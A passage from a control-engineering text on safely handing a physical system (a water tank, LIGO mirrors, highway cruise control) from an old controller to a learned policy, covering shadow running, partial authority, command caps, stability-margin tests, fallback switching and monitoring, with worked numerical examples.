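| Fallback | old controller ran before and after the policy | ordinary cruise control if a driver engaged the system off the highway |
| Monitoring | error and command spectra | equipment status during drives, and roadside cameras |
| Retesting after a counterpart changes | none reported | none reported |

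In shadow running, the policy receives live measurements and computes commands, but the old controller still runs the plant. This catches wrong units, reversed signs and late measurements at almost no risk. It can't test stability, because the policy's commands don't affect the plant.

Shadow running can also be misleading when a policy has memory. Suppose a tank policy adds up past errors with a gain of 0.1 per second squared, and the old controller leaves a steady error of 0.2 cm. After an hour in shadow, the policy's flow command has reached 72 cm per second. The engineer has to reset this memory before the handover. The Livingston policy also takes its own previous commands as input, and in shadow those would differ from the commands the mirrors received.

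### Limited authority

The next step is to give the policy a share β of the control:

u = (1 − β)u_old + βu_new

The engineer raises β from zero to one in stages, and the old controller's share has to fall as the policy's share rises. If the tank has a delay of 0.2 seconds and both controllers have a gain of 4, the tank is stable under either one alone. But if the engineer keeps the old controller at full strength while fading in the policy, the tank becomes unstable when the policy reaches 96% of its strength.

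Sharing control can fail even when the shares add up to one. Take a plant that integrates its input three times, so that d³x/dt³ = u. These two controllers both stabilise it:

- old: u = −0.005x − 0.1 dx/dt − 0.1 d²x/dt²
- new: u = −50x − 10 dx/dt − 10 d²x/dt²

The loop is unstable at β = 0.25 because the new controller needs at least half its gain to stabilise this plant, and the old one is too weak to make up the difference. The engineer should therefore check every planned share on a model before using it on the plant.

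Another option is to cap the policy's commands. Suppose the old tank controller has a gain of 2, and someone adds a policy with a gain of 10 but limits its flow to 0.1 cm per second. The total gain is too high for a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the level oscillates. The swing stops growing at about 0.02 cm to either side because the old controller can handle larger errors, so the fault is visible but not dangerous. The cap works only if the rest of the loop is stable without the policy. This was not the case at Livingston, where the policy had sole control of an unstable motion.

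In the highway test, the policy's speed setting had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed. Limits can also apply to gains. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), a policy adjusts the gains of a conventional controller but can't raise them above fixed maximums.

### Injecting test signals at partial authority

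At each stage, the engineer adds a small test signal and measures the frequency response L of the whole loop, with the counterparts running. Near an operating point, two measurements predict the response under full authority:

L(1) = L(0) + [L(β) − L(0)]/β

Suppose the old tank controller has a gain of 2 and the total gain rises to 3 when the policy has a quarter of the control. The formula gives a gain of 2 + 1/0.25 = 6 under full authority. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the gain margin would then be 2.3 dB, so the engineer can stop increasing the policy's share of control well before it reaches full authority.

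The prediction magnifies measurement errors. At β = 0.25, it multiplies an error in L(β) by 4 and an error in L(0) by 3, so small shares need long measurements. The engineer should repeat the measurement at larger shares, and with more than one signal size if the policy is nonlinear. At LIGO, the risk of losing resonance would limit the size of these signals as well.

### Falling back to the old controller

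The old controller is the natural fallback, but it has to take over early enough. In the earlier example of the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, commands are limited to between −1 and 1, so recovery is impossible once x passes 1. If the alarm sounds at x = 0.5, the fallback has 0.69 seconds to act if the policy then sends no command, but only 0.29 seconds if the policy is pushing the wrong way at full strength.

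Switching controllers can disturb the plant. If the old controller adds up past errors, the total goes out of date while it is idle, and its first command after switching back may jump. Engineers avoid this by continuously adjusting the idle controller's total so that its output matches the command in use. The Livingston tests switched from the old controller to the policy and back, but Buchli and colleagues don't report the size of any jump.

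Because repeated switching can also destabilise the loop, the old controller should keep control after a fallback until someone has found the cause.

### Monitoring and retesting

A monitor should watch for growing oscillations around the crossover frequency. The further the loop is past its stability limit, the faster the monitor must act. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a total gain of 8, an oscillation in the tank doubles about every 11 seconds. With a gain of 10, it doubles in 0.8 seconds, about one cycle. An operator might have time to respond at a gain of 8, but a gain of 10 requires an automatic fallback.

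The monitor should record each controller's commands as well as the plant's measurements, to help find the source of an oscillation. In the tank, a controller adds to the oscillation if the level error multiplied by that controller's commanded flow has a positive average. For a controller that only applies a gain to a delayed measurement, this first happens when the delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle. Alarm limits may also need adjusting for the policy. At Livingston, limits based on the old controller's steadier commands could have caused false alarms.

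Monitoring can't replace a new margin test when something in the loop changes. The operator should repeat the test after:

- a software update or new settings in any counterpart;
- the addition or removal of a controller;
- a change in network, sampling rate or filtering;
- new policy weights, or new scaling of the policy's inputs;
- a plant change outside the range already tested.

In the highway deployments, a manufacturer's update to the cruise control could change how a car responds to the same speed setting, even if the learned policy stays the same. Suppliers therefore need to announce such updates in advance, and the operator can return the policy to limited authority until testing is complete.

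The test has to cover the fallback too. Suppose the old tank controller has a gain of 4, and the policy that replaced it and a counterpart each have a gain of 2. Later, the counterpart's owner raises its gain to 4. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the tank is still stable under the policy, at a total gain of 6. If an alarm then brings back the old controller, the total rises to 8 and the tank becomes unstable.
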